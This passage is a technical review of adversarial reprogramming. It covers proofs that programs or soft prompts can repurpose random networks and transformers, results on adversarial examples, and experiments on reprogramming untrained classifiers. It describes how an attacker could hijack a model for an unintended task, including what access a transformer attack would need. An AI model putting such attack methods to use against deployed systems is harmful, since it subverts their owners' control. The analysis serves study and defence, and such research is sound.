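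If k is larger than d, the biases that a program can produce fill only a d-dimensional part of the k-dimensional space. For example, if two units share a single input and have weights 1 and 2, a program p gives them the biases p and 2p. No program can turn off the second unit without changing the first. The condition k ≤ d is enough for the proof, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, and a program might do well without producing exactly the biases in p′. Englert and Lazić suggest relaxing the condition in future work.

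Their program covers the whole input, including the part with the data. In the usual attack, the program is only the frame around the data, so k can be no larger than the number of values in that frame. For MNIST digits in a 224 × 224 colour image, the frame has 148,176 values, which is easily enough for a fully connected first layer. A convolutional first layer can have more units than the input has values, because it applies the same small filters at many positions. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the first layer has 802,816 units for 150,528 input values, so the theorem would not cover it even if the rest of the network were simple enough.

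The width condition also means that the program lacks the universality of bias learning. For a fixed input size, bias learning can approximate any continuous function only because the network can be as wide as necessary, whereas here the width cannot exceed d. N(x + p) is the function N shifted by p, so adding a program moves the data elsewhere in the input space. Englert and Lazić describe their programs as points where the boundary between the network's two answers behaves approximately as the task requires. In their construction, N(p) is exactly zero, so the program lies on that boundary.

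### How noisy and how large the data can be

A corollary turns the bound into conditions on how fast the quantities can grow with d. Let k grow like d^κ, with ρ at most on the order of d^r and 1/τ at most on the order of d^t, and let the task become harder as d grows. If

r < 1 − κ/2 and t < κ/2,

then the expected accuracy comes as close to 100% as desired for large enough d. The table evaluates the conditions for a narrow and a wide network and, ignoring all constants, for d = 10,000.

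| | k near √d | k near d |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of k (κ) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Exponent of ρ (r) | below 3/4 | below 1/2 |
| Exponent of 1/τ (t) | below 1/4 | below 1/2 |
| Hidden units at d = 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Length of the data (ρ) | below 1,000 | below 100 |
| Bias towards the right value (τ) | above 0.1 | above 0.01 |

The wide network can handle much noisier data, in which each coordinate is right only slightly more than 51% of the time instead of 60%, because it averages over more units. The signal exceeds the noise once τ is well above 1/√k. But its inputs must be shorter, because the bias on each unhelpful unit weakens as the number of such units grows, and longer inputs overcome that bias more often.

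If k is much smaller than d, the program has a length of about √d, which is 100 in this example. The data can therefore be longer than the program in a narrow network, but has to be shorter in a wide one. When k gets close to d, the proof no longer gives a useful limit on the program's length, because W may shrink some directions almost to nothing. The equations still have a solution, but it may contain numbers too large for an image format with a fixed range of pixel values.

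Englert and Lazić proved a similar result for Gaussian tasks, so the result doesn't depend on data that takes only two values. In these tasks, the two class centres are again opposite points and the noise is Gaussian. Under some further limits on scale, the noise can be longer than a class centre by any factor well below √k.

In this construction, the ability comes from both the program and the random network, and neither can do the task alone. The program selects which units to turn off, much like a mask over whole units, and the combined response of the remaining units roughly tracks φ·x. However, to build the program, the attacker must already know φ or estimate it from labelled examples. Anyone who knows φ can classify an input with d additions and subtractions, whereas the network needs about k·d multiplications. So the theorem proves that a program exists for this task, but the attacker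 gains no useful computation from it.

The attacker also needs the weights to sort the units and solve the equations, but with them does not need to run any optimisation. Englert and Lazić leave open whether gradient descent would find an equally good program.

### Training that leaves only two directions

The second theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network of any width after training on orthogonally separable data, meaning that any two examples have a positive inner product if they are from the same class and a zero or negative one if they are from different classes. The network is trained for infinite time with gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

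On such data, every step pushes a hidden unit in a consistent direction. If the unit's output weight is positive, training adds multiples of the class +1 examples and subtracts multiples of the class −1 examples, in both cases using only examples that the unit responds to. Neither change lowers the unit's sum for class +1 examples or raises it for class −1 examples. The opposite happens in units with a negative output weight. As training continues, the network's weights grow without limit, and the random starting values become negligible by comparison.

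In the limit, Englert and Lazić prove, every unit with a positive output weight points in a single direction v₊, and every unit with a negative output weight points in a single direction v₋, except for units whose share of the total weight shrinks to zero. Here, v₊ is the shortest vector for which v₊·x is at least 1 for every class +1 training example x, and v₋ is the same for class −1. Apart from an overall scale, a network with any number of units then computes

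N(x) = ReLU(v₊·x) − ReLU(v₋·x)

Phuong and Lampert had proved a similar convergence result in 2021, but they assumed that the weights start out small and that certain training examples span the whole input space. Englert and Lazić needed neither assumption.

A program can now set only two biases. Let c be the cosine of the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋, and let m be +1 if the attacker reads the network's labels as they are and −1 if the attacker swaps them. According to their Proposition 4, if m·c is negative, then for every program p,

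accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1/2)·exp(−2dτ²c²)

For d = 784, τ = 0.1, c = −0.5 and unswapped labels, the exponent is −2 × 784 × 0.01 × 0.25 = −3.92, and the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0198, or about 51%. This is close to guessing, even though a simple majority count solves the task almost perfectly.

Whatever the program, the network gets almost all of at least one class wrong. If the program adds at least as much to v₋·x as to v₊·x, the output can be positive only when v₊·x is greater than v₋·x. Because c is negative, this is rare among class +1 inputs, so the network gets almost all of them wrong. If the program adds at least as much to v₊·x as to v₋·x, the network gets almost all of class −1 wrong.

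### How much protection this gives

Unless c is exactly zero, the condition on m·c holds for one of the two label mappings and fails for the other, so an attacker can easily satisfy it by choosing the right mapping. Englert and Lazić write that a different mapping chosen in advance cannot fix the failure. This is true for an attacker who must choose a mapping before knowing the task, but attackers normally know their task.

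In the example with c = −0.5, the attacker can swap the labels and add a program that raises v₊·x and v₋·x by the same large amount. This keeps both ReLUs on for every input, so the network computes (v₊ − v₋)·x, a linear classifier that points the right way for the swapped labels. If v₊ and v₋ point in exactly opposite directions, the network already gives the same answers as this classifier and needs no program. With the labels swapped, the inequality behind Proposition 4 guarantees the attacker at least 98% accuracy.

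The loss of directions is a more serious obstacle. After this training, the output depends on only two numbers, v₊·x and v₋·x. In high dimensions, most patterns φ are almost perpendicular to both vectors, so the two numbers contain little information about the class. With d = 784, τ = 0.1 and a random φ, even the best classifier based on those two numbers would typically reach only about 60% accuracy, assuming v₊ and v₋ spread their weight over many pixels. Neither swapping the labels nor changing the program can raise this limit.

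Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, separate these two kinds of failure for any classifier that returns only a label. They prove that the error remaining even with unlimited data is the sum of two parts. One arises because the network's labels contain too little information about the attacker's classes, and the other because the allowed label mappings do not include the right one. The failure at c = −0.5 comes from the limited choice of mappings, and the failure for a random φ comes mainly from the lack of information in the labels.

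The training result rests on very restrictive assumptions. Raw images, for example, are generally not orthogonally separable. Their pixel values are never negative, so two images from different classes have a positive inner product unless every pixel is zero in at least one of them. The result also requires a two-layer network without biases, an exponential or logistic loss, and an initialisation in which each unit's output weight is equal in magnitude to the length of its input weight vector. This last condition is mild, because a ReLU unit's input and output weights can be rescaled to meet it without changing the unit's contribution to the output. A bigger limitation is that the theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training and does not establish how much training is enough for reprogramming to fail.

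Englert and Lazić list an experimental test of long training as future work. The networks that attackers have reprogrammed most successfully were trained on ImageNet, so ordinary training does not prevent the attack. The theorem shows that training can prevent it, but a company that used such training as a defence would also make its classifier depend on only two numbers.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

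Related proofs show that random networks also have ordinary adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to one input flips the answer. Flipping one answer is much easier than making the network perform a new task, and mathematicians have proved it possible for far more kinds of network.

For an input x of length √d, the output of a typical random network and its gradient with respect to x both have a magnitude of around 1. Moving the input a distance of around 1 along the gradient can therefore push the output past zero. This distance is about 1/√d of the input's length. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so the change is a fraction of one percent, up to a constant factor. The calculation only works if the gradient stays almost the same along the way, and most of the work in the proofs is showing that it does.

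Daniely and Schacham proved this in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The narrowing ensures that the gradient doesn't vanish, for much the same reason that k ≤ d ensures a solution to Wp = p′. They also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The images had a Euclidean length of 28, and gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of most of them.

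The narrowing is unnecessary for two-layer networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step along the gradient finds an adversarial example even when the network is much wider than its input, as long as the width is less than exponential in d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Montanari and Wu only had to show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction.

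Near-linearity makes adversarial examples easy to find, but a program has to do more than shift the output of a linear function. Bubeck and colleagues show that a random two-layer network is almost linear around an input of length √d, as long as changes to that input are much shorter than √d. Englert and Lazić's program has a length of about √d, so it takes the data well outside this nearly linear region. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the program would be several hundred times longer than a typical adversarial perturbation.

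Bubeck and colleagues also note that, for ReLU networks, the step can follow a direction that does not depend on the input, namely the sum of all the a_j·w_j. A step along this direction makes the output positive for most inputs, and a step the other way makes it negative. This is a universal perturbation. It pushes both classes to the same side, so the sign of the output does not distinguish them.

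How much of a random network's behaviour survives training depends on how far the weights move. Wang, Ullah and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) that a single gradient step also finds adversarial examples in two-layer networks after "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. At the other extreme, the training in Englert and Lazić's second theorem makes the starting values irrelevant.

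### Deeper networks

The theory of adversarial examples now covers some convolutional networks. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), Daniely proved that adversarial examples exist in networks whose first layer is a random convolutional layer. For some activation functions, this holds whatever layered network follows that layer. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), Daniely and Mehalel showed that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples at a relative distance of about 1/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

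Englert and Lazić left deeper networks to future work, and no later proof seems to extend their first theorem on reprogramming to random networks with more than two layers. Their construction does not carry over directly. In a two-layer network, each hidden unit feeds straight into the output, so the sign of a_j·(w_j·φ) determines whether the unit helps. In a deeper network, the effect of a first-layer unit depends on which later units are active, which changes from one input to the next. The program also cannot set the biases of later layers separately, because it affects them only through the first layer.

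Very deep random networks may be impossible to reprogram. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows as a large enough power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function. This rules out adversarial examples, and it would leave a reprogrammed network almost no way to distinguish inputs. The result applies to networks without the normalisation layers that practical image classifiers use to rescale their signals.

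Ye, Chen and Liu's recent work covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth, trained or untrained. They study how many labelled examples an attacker needs to find a program and label mapping almost as good as the best available. For programs that the attacker adds to the input, the number grows roughly in proportion to (D₁ + D₂)/ε², where ε is the allowed gap in accuracy, D₁ measures how many different patterns of labels the programs can produce on a set of inputs, and D₂ measures how many ways the mapping can relabel them. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many examples. This result limits how many examples the search needs, but the best program for a deep random network could still perform poorly.

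## The proof that prompts let a random transformer approximate a wide class of functions

An adversarial program for an image network can't contain more numbers than the image has pixel values. A soft prompt can be much larger, because the user can keep adding vectors in front of a transformer's input. Several groups have proved that such prompts can make a frozen transformer approximate almost any continuous function, but until 2026 they chose the transformer's weights to make the proof work. Hsu and Lai then proved a similar result for one attention layer with random weights.

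### Earlier proofs with purpose-built weights

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, round all inputs and outputs to a grid. Only finitely many functions map one grid to another, so they assign each function a prompt and build a transformer that computes whichever function the prompt selects. Any function whose slope is limited is close to one of these functions. The prompt is only an index, so the weights must already contain every function. With one input number, one output number and ten grid values for each, there are already 10¹⁰ functions, and a finer grid requires a larger network.

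*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the network to one attention layer and two very wide feedforward layers, which process each position separately. However, the prompts in this construction are impractically long. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) calculates that storing two examples of two tokens each, with vectors the size of those in the language model BERT, would require a prompt length of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰.

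*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves, without needing a list of functions, that a single attention head can use added vectors to approximate any continuous function on a sphere. Each vector acts as a control point, with one part marking a location on the sphere and another giving the desired output there. Attention gives more weight to control points near the input, so the output is a blend of the values set nearby. But the bound on the number of control points is enormous. On an eight-dimensional sphere, the lowest-dimensional sphere the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by more than 10¹¹³.

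In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) put a description of a small neural network into the prompt. Their transformer uses this description to compute the small network layer by layer as it generates tokens. For functions of p variables that are s times differentiable, a prompt length on the order of ε^(−p/2s) is enough for an error of ε. With four variables and s = 2, halving the error doubles the prompt length. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is one finite transformer that can exactly compute any computable function if given the right prompt.

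All these proofs rely on specially chosen weights. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their "pretrained" transformers are constructed rather than trained. The results show that one can build a programmable machine from transformer parts, but not that an ordinary transformer is one. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), adds that Petrov and colleagues' guarantee does not imply that anyone could learn the right vectors in practice.

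### A weighted average of known answers

Hsu and Lai use a network with one attention layer, one head and no feedforward layers. In their simpler version, only the attention weights are random. The query x, the input whose answer the user wants, becomes the vector (x, 1, 0, …, 0) with d_h entries, where d_h is the network's width. The soft prompt consists of n vectors, p₁ to p_n, placed before the query vector. The network's answer is the last entry of the attention output at the query's position.

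They make this network imitate the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a statistical method from 1964. Given n examples x_i with known answers y_i, it estimates the answer at x as

K(x) = Σ y_i·exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²)

This is a weighted average of the known answers in which nearer examples weigh more. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose there are two examples, x = 0.5 with answer 2 and x = 1.5 with answer 4, and the query is x = 0.5. With h = 1, the weights are 1 and 0.607, and the estimate is 2.755. With h = 0.5, the farther example's weight falls to 0.135, and the estimate falls to 2.238.

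Attention computes a weighted average too, and its weights are also exponentials divided by their sum. The prompt therefore has to make each attention score equal to the matching exponent in the estimator. The exponent contains a squared distance, whereas the score is only a linear function of x plus a constant. But the squared distance expands to

−‖x − x_i‖²/2h² = −‖x‖²/2h² + x·x_i/h² − ‖x_i‖²/2h²

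The term −‖x‖²/2h² is the same for every example, so it cancels when the estimator divides by the sum of the weights. The rest is linear in x plus a constant, like the score.

### One linear system for each prompt vector

The score between the query and the prompt vector p_i is x·(Ap_i) + b·p_i, where the table A and the list b come from the network's random attention weights. If p_i receives all the attention, the network outputs c·p_i, where c is another list of random weights. Hsu and Lai therefore need a p_i that satisfies

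Ap_i = x_i/h²
b·p_i = −‖x_i‖²/2h² + β
c·p_i = y_i

For the example x_i = 0.5 with answer y_i = 2, taking h = 1 and β = 3, the right-hand sides are 0.5, −0.125 + 3 = 2.875, and 2. An input of d_in numbers gives d_in + 2 equations for the d_h unknown entries of p_i. When the unknowns outnumber the equations, there are infinitely many solutions, and the pseudoinverse, a standard matrix formula, gives the shortest one.

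Attention also compares the query with itself, so the query's own vector enters the average alongside the prompt vectors. The number β reduces this unwanted contribution. Adding β to every prompt vector's score multiplies their weights by e^β and leaves the query's own weight unchanged, so the query's share of the average shrinks while the prompt vectors keep their proportions relative to one another.

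A network of width 3 with round-number weights shows the effect. With A = (1, 1, 0), b = (0, 1, 1), c = (1, 0, 1) and β = 3, the prompt vector for the first example is (−0.1875, 0.6875, 2.1875). The table uses both examples above, a query of 0.5 and h = 1. The estimator gives 2.755 for these values.

| β | Attention the query pays to itself | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 1.042 |
| 3 | 14% | 2.448 |
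| 10 | 0.01% | 2.755 |

One could also repeat the whole prompt many times, or use a form of attention that stops the query from attending to itself. Hsu and Lai prefer the shift because the error falls exponentially with β without lengthening the prompt.

### Why random weights make the equations solvable

The system has a solution for every right-hand side if its d_in + 2 rows of coefficients are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Each row contains d_h numbers, so the rows can be independent only if the width d_h is at least d_in + 2.

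Apart from a constant factor, the rows in A and b are the first d_in + 1 rows of a product of two random matrices. The second matrix is square, so it is invertible unless its determinant is zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the random entries, and the set of entries where it is zero has no volume, just as a line has no area, so a Gaussian draw lands there with probability 0. By the same argument, the first d_in + 1 rows of the first matrix are linearly independent, and multiplying them by an invertible matrix keeps them independent. The last row, c, comes from a separate random draw. It would make the rows dependent only if it landed in the lower-dimensional space spanned by the others, which also has probability 0.

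Hsu and Lai extend this to a fully random network, in which the maps into and out of the attention layer are also random. The equations change slightly, but the argument about independent rows is the same.

Extra width helps here, whereas it was an obstacle in Englert and Lazić's proof. Their single program had to set the bias of every hidden unit, so each extra unit added an equation. In the transformer, each prompt vector has its own system of equations, and extra width adds unknowns to it without adding equations.

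The result is also universal in a stronger sense than the theorems on masks and biases, which may need a wider network for each reduction in error. With prompting, a single random draw of the weights gives, with probability 1, a network that can approximate every function in the class to within any chosen error, and only the prompt has to grow as that error shrinks.

### How the error falls with prompt length

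The functions must be Hölder continuous, which means that between two points at distance t, the function changes by at most a constant times t^α, for some α between 0 and 1. When α = 1, this is a limit on the slope. The inputs lie on a smooth, bounded shape of dimension d_X, such as the surface of a ball, for which d_X = 2. The n examples are random points on this shape, and their answers may contain bounded noise. Hsu and Lai prove that the average squared error is then at most on the order of

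n^(−2α/(2α + d_X))·(log n)^(1 + 3d_X/2)

For α = 1 on a surface, the first factor is n^(−1/2), so quadrupling the prompt length halves the squared error if we ignore the logarithm. The rate comes from a compromise over the bandwidth, which in this case is h = n^(−1/4). A narrow bandwidth keeps distant, misleading examples out of the average but leaves fewer examples to average out the noise. With 256 examples, h is 1/4, and the squared errors from distant examples and from noise are each on the order of 1/16. With 4,096 examples, h is 1/8 and each is on the order of 1/64.

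But the logarithm matters at realistic sizes. On a surface it enters as (log n)⁴, so the full expression only starts to fall once n exceeds about 3,000. The theorem therefore guarantees little about short prompts, although they did much better in the tests than it guarantees.

Apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better worst-case rate from the same noisy examples. The rate depends on the dimension of the shape, not on the number of input coordinates, but it worsens quickly as that dimension rises. If d_X = 20 and α = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

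### The cost in the size of the prompt vectors

As the bandwidth narrows, the right-hand sides of the equations grow, so β must grow too. On a surface with α = 1, the length of the prompt vectors grows roughly as √n, so a prompt with four times as many vectors needs them to be about twice as long.

Greater width at first reduces the vector length needed, because a solution can spread over more entries. If only the attention weights are random, the bound on vector length is on the order of √n/√d_h + 1. In the fully random network, it is on the order of √n/d_h + √d_h, which falls and then rises as the network gets wider. The rise comes from the query's score with itself, which can be on the order of d_h^1.5 when the input map is random too. That is about 4,000 at a width of 256, and β has to be large enough to outweigh it. Hsu and Lai's measurements showed the same fall and rise.

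These figures assume weights with a variance of 1. Networks meant for training usually start with much smaller random weights, which would change the bounds on vector length, but the equations would still be solvable.

### Tests on a sphere

Hsu and Lai tested the construction on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions. The target was a smooth, wavy function with absolute values up to about 2.6, and they added random noise between −1 and 1 to the known answers. They used networks of width 256 and ran every test with 10 random seeds.

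The constructed prompts worked as the theory predicts. The squared difference between the network and the Nadaraya-Watson estimator fell with the square of the prompt length and exponentially with β. Both versions of the network predicted the target function with almost the same error as the estimator, and this error fell at about the predicted rate of n^(−1/2).

The estimator was one of four methods they compared with their construction. The other three used Adam to train either the prompt or the weights.

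| Method | Only attention random | Everything random |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed prompt, random weights | matched the estimator | matched the estimator |
| Trained prompt, random weights | error fell slightly faster than with the constructed prompt | learned nothing useful |
| Random prompt, trained weights | did very well, perhaps better than trained prompts | learned nothing useful |
| No prompt, trained weights | squared error stayed near 1 | squared error stayed near 1 |

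The network without a prompt could not learn because attention over a single vector gives that vector 100% of the attention, regardless of its score. The output is therefore a linear function of the query plus a constant, no matter how well one trains the weights.

In the fully random network, training a prompt failed even though a good prompt provably existed and Hsu and Lai had already calculated one. The network had expressivity without trainability, a possibility that Elsayed and colleagues could not rule out when their own attack on untrained networks mostly failed. Hsu and Lai say the cause was almost certainly numerical. With unit-variance weights, the attention scores are so large that gradient methods fail. If one vector's score exceeds another's by 20, for instance, the second vector gets about two billionths of the first's attention weight, and changing the second vector slightly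 has almost no effect on the loss.

The comparison is therefore somewhat biased against training. Training might have succeeded with smaller random weights, but Hsu and Lai did not report that test. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* found that trained prompts can work on random transformers for finite data sets.

### Whether pretraining is optional

Hsu and Lai conclude that "pretraining is optional" in the sense of approximation theory. This is correct about which functions a prompt can produce, but it would be misleading as an explanation of where the ability to do a task comes from.

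The constructed prompt contains one vector for each labelled example. Multiplying each vector by the network's weights gives back x_i/h² and y_i, so anyone who knows the weights and the bandwidth can recover the whole data set from the prompt. On the sphere, each vector has 256 entries but encodes only three coordinates and one answer. The prompt is the data set in a different coordinate system, and the random weights only define that system.

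The network contributes exponentials, division and averaging, which are the same for every task and come from the design of attention, not from any particular random weights. This supports the view that the network is generic machinery that the prompt configures. If the network instead supplied random features for the prompt to choose from, we would expect a wider network to give a smaller error. In Hsu and Lai's theorem, the error bound depends on the length of the prompt and does not improve with width.

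Using the network also doesn't save computation. Someone who has the examples can evaluate the Nadaraya-Watson formula directly, with three multiplications per example for the product x·x_i, while the network works with vectors of 256 numbers.

Pretraining could still greatly reduce the number of examples a task needs. The estimator assumes only that nearby inputs have similar answers, which is why it needs so many examples in high dimensions. A pretrained network may already have features that make a new task easy to learn from a few examples, and the theorem does not cover this. Hsu and Lai's construction is also only one way to write a prompt. In the simpler network, trained prompts of the same length did slightly better, and it is still unknown whether far fewer vectors could achieve the same accuracy.

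### How much a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues proved limits on what a prompt can make any transformer memorise, whether its weights are random or trained. They assume that all vectors have length at most r and that moving the prompt by a small distance changes the output by at most L times that distance.

The proof is a counting argument. Very similar prompts produce almost the same outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of distinguishable results. The number of ways to assign answers to k inputs, however, grows exponentially with k. Beyond a certain k, most assignments can't be produced by any prompt of that length, and this threshold grows only in proportion to the prompt length.

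In the formula for single-token inputs, the threshold is log(3Lr/ε)/log(r/3ε) answers per prompt vector, where ε is the permitted error. If r is 30 times ε and L is 10, the threshold is about three. Raising L to 1,000 increases it to only about five.

Hsu and Lai's prompts use one vector per example, so their length also grows linearly with the number of examples. But Meyer and colleagues count answers that are whole vectors, whereas Hsu and Lai's network returns a single number. The same kind of count would allow many more answers per prompt vector when each answer is a single number, so it doesn't rule out much shorter prompts for Hsu and Lai's network.

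*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* proves that a transformer of constant size can memorise n input-output pairs with a prompt of length about √(nN), where N is the length of each sequence. For 10,000 pairs of 25 tokens each, that is about 500 prompt vectors, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The prompt length grows more slowly than Meyer and colleagues' limit allows, so the result must depart from at least one of their assumptions, such as a fixed bound on vector length or a fixed precision.

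Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit on memory that no prompt can exceed, however long it is. Attention takes averages, so a very long prompt affects the output only through the proportions of different vectors in it. At any fixed precision, only finitely many sets of proportions are distinguishable. This limit is compatible with a universal approximation theorem, which requires unlimited memory as the error shrinks, because Hsu and Lai's prompt vectors get longer as n grows, so no fixed r covers all their prompts.

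Meyer and colleagues present this maximum as the first formal proof of a known weakness of language models, which often do worse with very long inputs, but the theorem seems too weak to explain this weakness. Ignoring smaller terms, the maximum is about (2Lr)^d for vectors with d entries. With d = 768, as in BERT, and Lr = 5, that is about 10⁷⁶⁸ examples, far more than any real prompt could contain. The linear limit is much more relevant in practice.

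### What the model leaves out

Hsu and Lai's network processes one query vector and returns one number, while language models process sequences. This matters because a single attention layer compares the prompt only with the vector at the output position. If two inputs end in the same token and differ only in the token before it, the prompt pulls both outputs towards the same point, though perhaps by different amounts.

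Wang and colleagues used this to construct two such examples that no prompt of any length can make a given one-layer transformer memorise. They assumed one attention head, full-rank weight matrices and a weak feedforward part. Meyer and colleagues removed most of these assumptions and extended the result to several heads and to approximate answers. They still require the feedforward weights to be small, which they consider a mild condition. Hu and colleagues' transformer also has only one attention layer, but they avoid the problem by designing powerful feedforward layers. Hsu and Lai avoid it because their query is the last token, so the prompt's scores change with every query.

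Real transformers also have many layers and heads, feedforward layers, connections that add each layer's input to its output, and usually normalisation. Hsu and Lai leave all of these to future work. They note that extra components usually make a network more expressive when its weights can be trained, but that this is less certain when the weights are random and only the prompt can change. Normalisation would interfere with their construction because it rescales vectors to a similar length, while the construction needs longer and longer vectors.

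The construction also requires prompt vectors that can take any value. A customer who types text into a chatbot can choose only from the vectors in the model's vocabulary, which will almost never include the solutions of the linear systems. To use the construction, an attacker would need to know the weights and be able to insert arbitrary vectors after the step that turns tokens into vectors.

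## Experiments on untrained image classifiers

The proofs so far cover networks with one hidden layer or one attention layer. The evidence for practical image classifiers, which have dozens of layers, comes from experiments. In 2018, most attempts to reprogram untrained image classifiers failed. Four years later, Englert and Lazić succeeded with several of the same designs after correcting how the random networks scale their signals.

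### The 2018 experiment

Elsayed and colleagues used six architectures (layer designs) built for ImageNet. Three belong to the Inception family, and three are residual networks, or ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output. The researchers framed each MNIST digit with the program to make an image 299 pixels wide, and used the first ten ImageNet classes to represent the ten digits.

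The attack worked on all six networks when they were trained on ImageNet. Other programs made the networks count white squares with at least 97.6% accuracy and classify small colour photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with 59% to 69% accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues then repeated the digit experiment with random weights.

| Architecture | Accuracy on MNIST, trained weights | Accuracy on MNIST, random weights |
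|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 96.5% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 95.3% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 96.6% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 95.0% | 93.3% |

The two lowest accuracies were 11.35% and 10.32% before rounding. Of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, 1,135 are ones and 1,032 are twos, so the first network probably answered "1" to every image and the second probably answered "2" to every image.

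The optimiser processed 4.8 to 20 million images for the random networks, or 80 to 333 passes through the training digits, so the failures were not due to stopping too early.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original training task is important for reprogramming. They thought this might seem surprising, since theory suggests that very wide networks can perform tasks without training their intermediate weights, and other researchers had used random networks to generate images. They therefore offered a simpler explanation, that the random weights may have been poorly scaled, while training leaves weights in better condition. However, an original task isn't always necessary, as the 50-layer ResNet reached 93% without one.

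### What the shuffled digits rule out

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether trained networks do well on digits because the features they learned from photographs, such as edge and curve detectors, also suit handwriting. They shuffled the pixels of the digits, which destroyed every visible shape, and reprogrammed the trained networks again. Accuracy was between 96.8% and 97.2%, and four of the six networks did better on the shuffled digits than on the ordinary ones.

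The attack therefore doesn't depend on any resemblance between digits and photographs. But training could still help in other ways, for example by giving the network well-scaled weights or many different features. Elsayed and colleagues ran the shuffled test only on trained networks, so we can't tell from it why the random ones failed.

The test also shows that MNIST is a weak test of how much a random network can do. A linear classifier does as well on shuffled digits as on the originals, because one can shuffle its weights in the same way as the pixels. A network can therefore classify most of these digits without recognising any shapes.

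### Later failures with text and images

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, found a similar gap between trained and random networks. They attacked a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, an LSTM (which reads a text from start to end) and a bidirectional LSTM (which reads it in both directions). An attacker can't add a pattern of pixels to text, so the program was a table that replaces each token with one from the target network's vocabulary, chosen according to the five tokens around it.

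One program made a question classifier identify the origin of surnames. It converted Portuguese surnames into strings of words that included "who". The classifier then assigned these strings to its class for questions about people, which the label mapping matched to Portuguese.

Neekhara and colleagues tested five pairs of original and adversarial tasks for each type of network. The adversarial tasks were sorting surnames into five origins, sorting questions into six types, and telling positive from negative Arabic tweets.

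| Network | Accuracy, trained weights | Accuracy, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.8% to 97.0% | 28.2% to 51.5% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 83.5% to 99.7% | 63.1% to 84.0% |
| Convolutional network | 86.5% to 99.2% | 33.5% to 93.1% |

The random LSTM did no better than chance (50%) on the tweets. Neekhara and colleagues concluded that the representations a network learns from its original task matter, but they repeated the warning about poorly scaled weights.

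Some of their random networks beat a simple baseline, a one-layer classifier trained on the same five-token window that the program looks at. The baseline reached 71.5% on surnames and 74.8% on tweets. A random convolutional network reached 93.1% on surnames, and two random networks reached about 84% on tweets, so these networks contributed something that the simple classifier lacked. The comparison somewhat favours the reprogrammed networks, because the surname program has about 400,000 adjustable numbers, while a one-layer classifier for that task needs fewer than 2,000.

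Zheng and colleagues experimented on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, and the more recent EfficientNet. They used MNIST and a set of handwritten Chinese digits as the adversarial tasks. They optimised each program on 5,000 images for 100 passes and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Network and weights | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on Chinese digits |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 90.1% | 97.2% |
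| AlexNet, trained on the other set of digits | 21.8% | 49.1% |
| AlexNet, random | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet, trained on ImageNet | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| EfficientNet, random | 11.8% | 9.0% |

The random EfficientNet had exactly the same accuracy before Zheng and colleagues optimised the program, so the optimisation achieved nothing.

AlexNet trained on Chinese digits was almost as hard to reprogram for MNIST as AlexNet with random weights, although the two tasks are very similar. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on a small, simple data set learns only a simple function, which gives an attacker little to reuse. Training can therefore produce a network that resists reprogramming, as Englert and Lazić's second theorem proves for an extreme case. In these experiments, training helped reprogramming most when the original task was large and varied.

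### Does gradient alignment explain the failures?

Zheng and colleagues explain the differences by how well the gradients from different examples agree. If g_i is the gradient of the loss for example i and g is the average of these gradients, they define the alignment as

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁)

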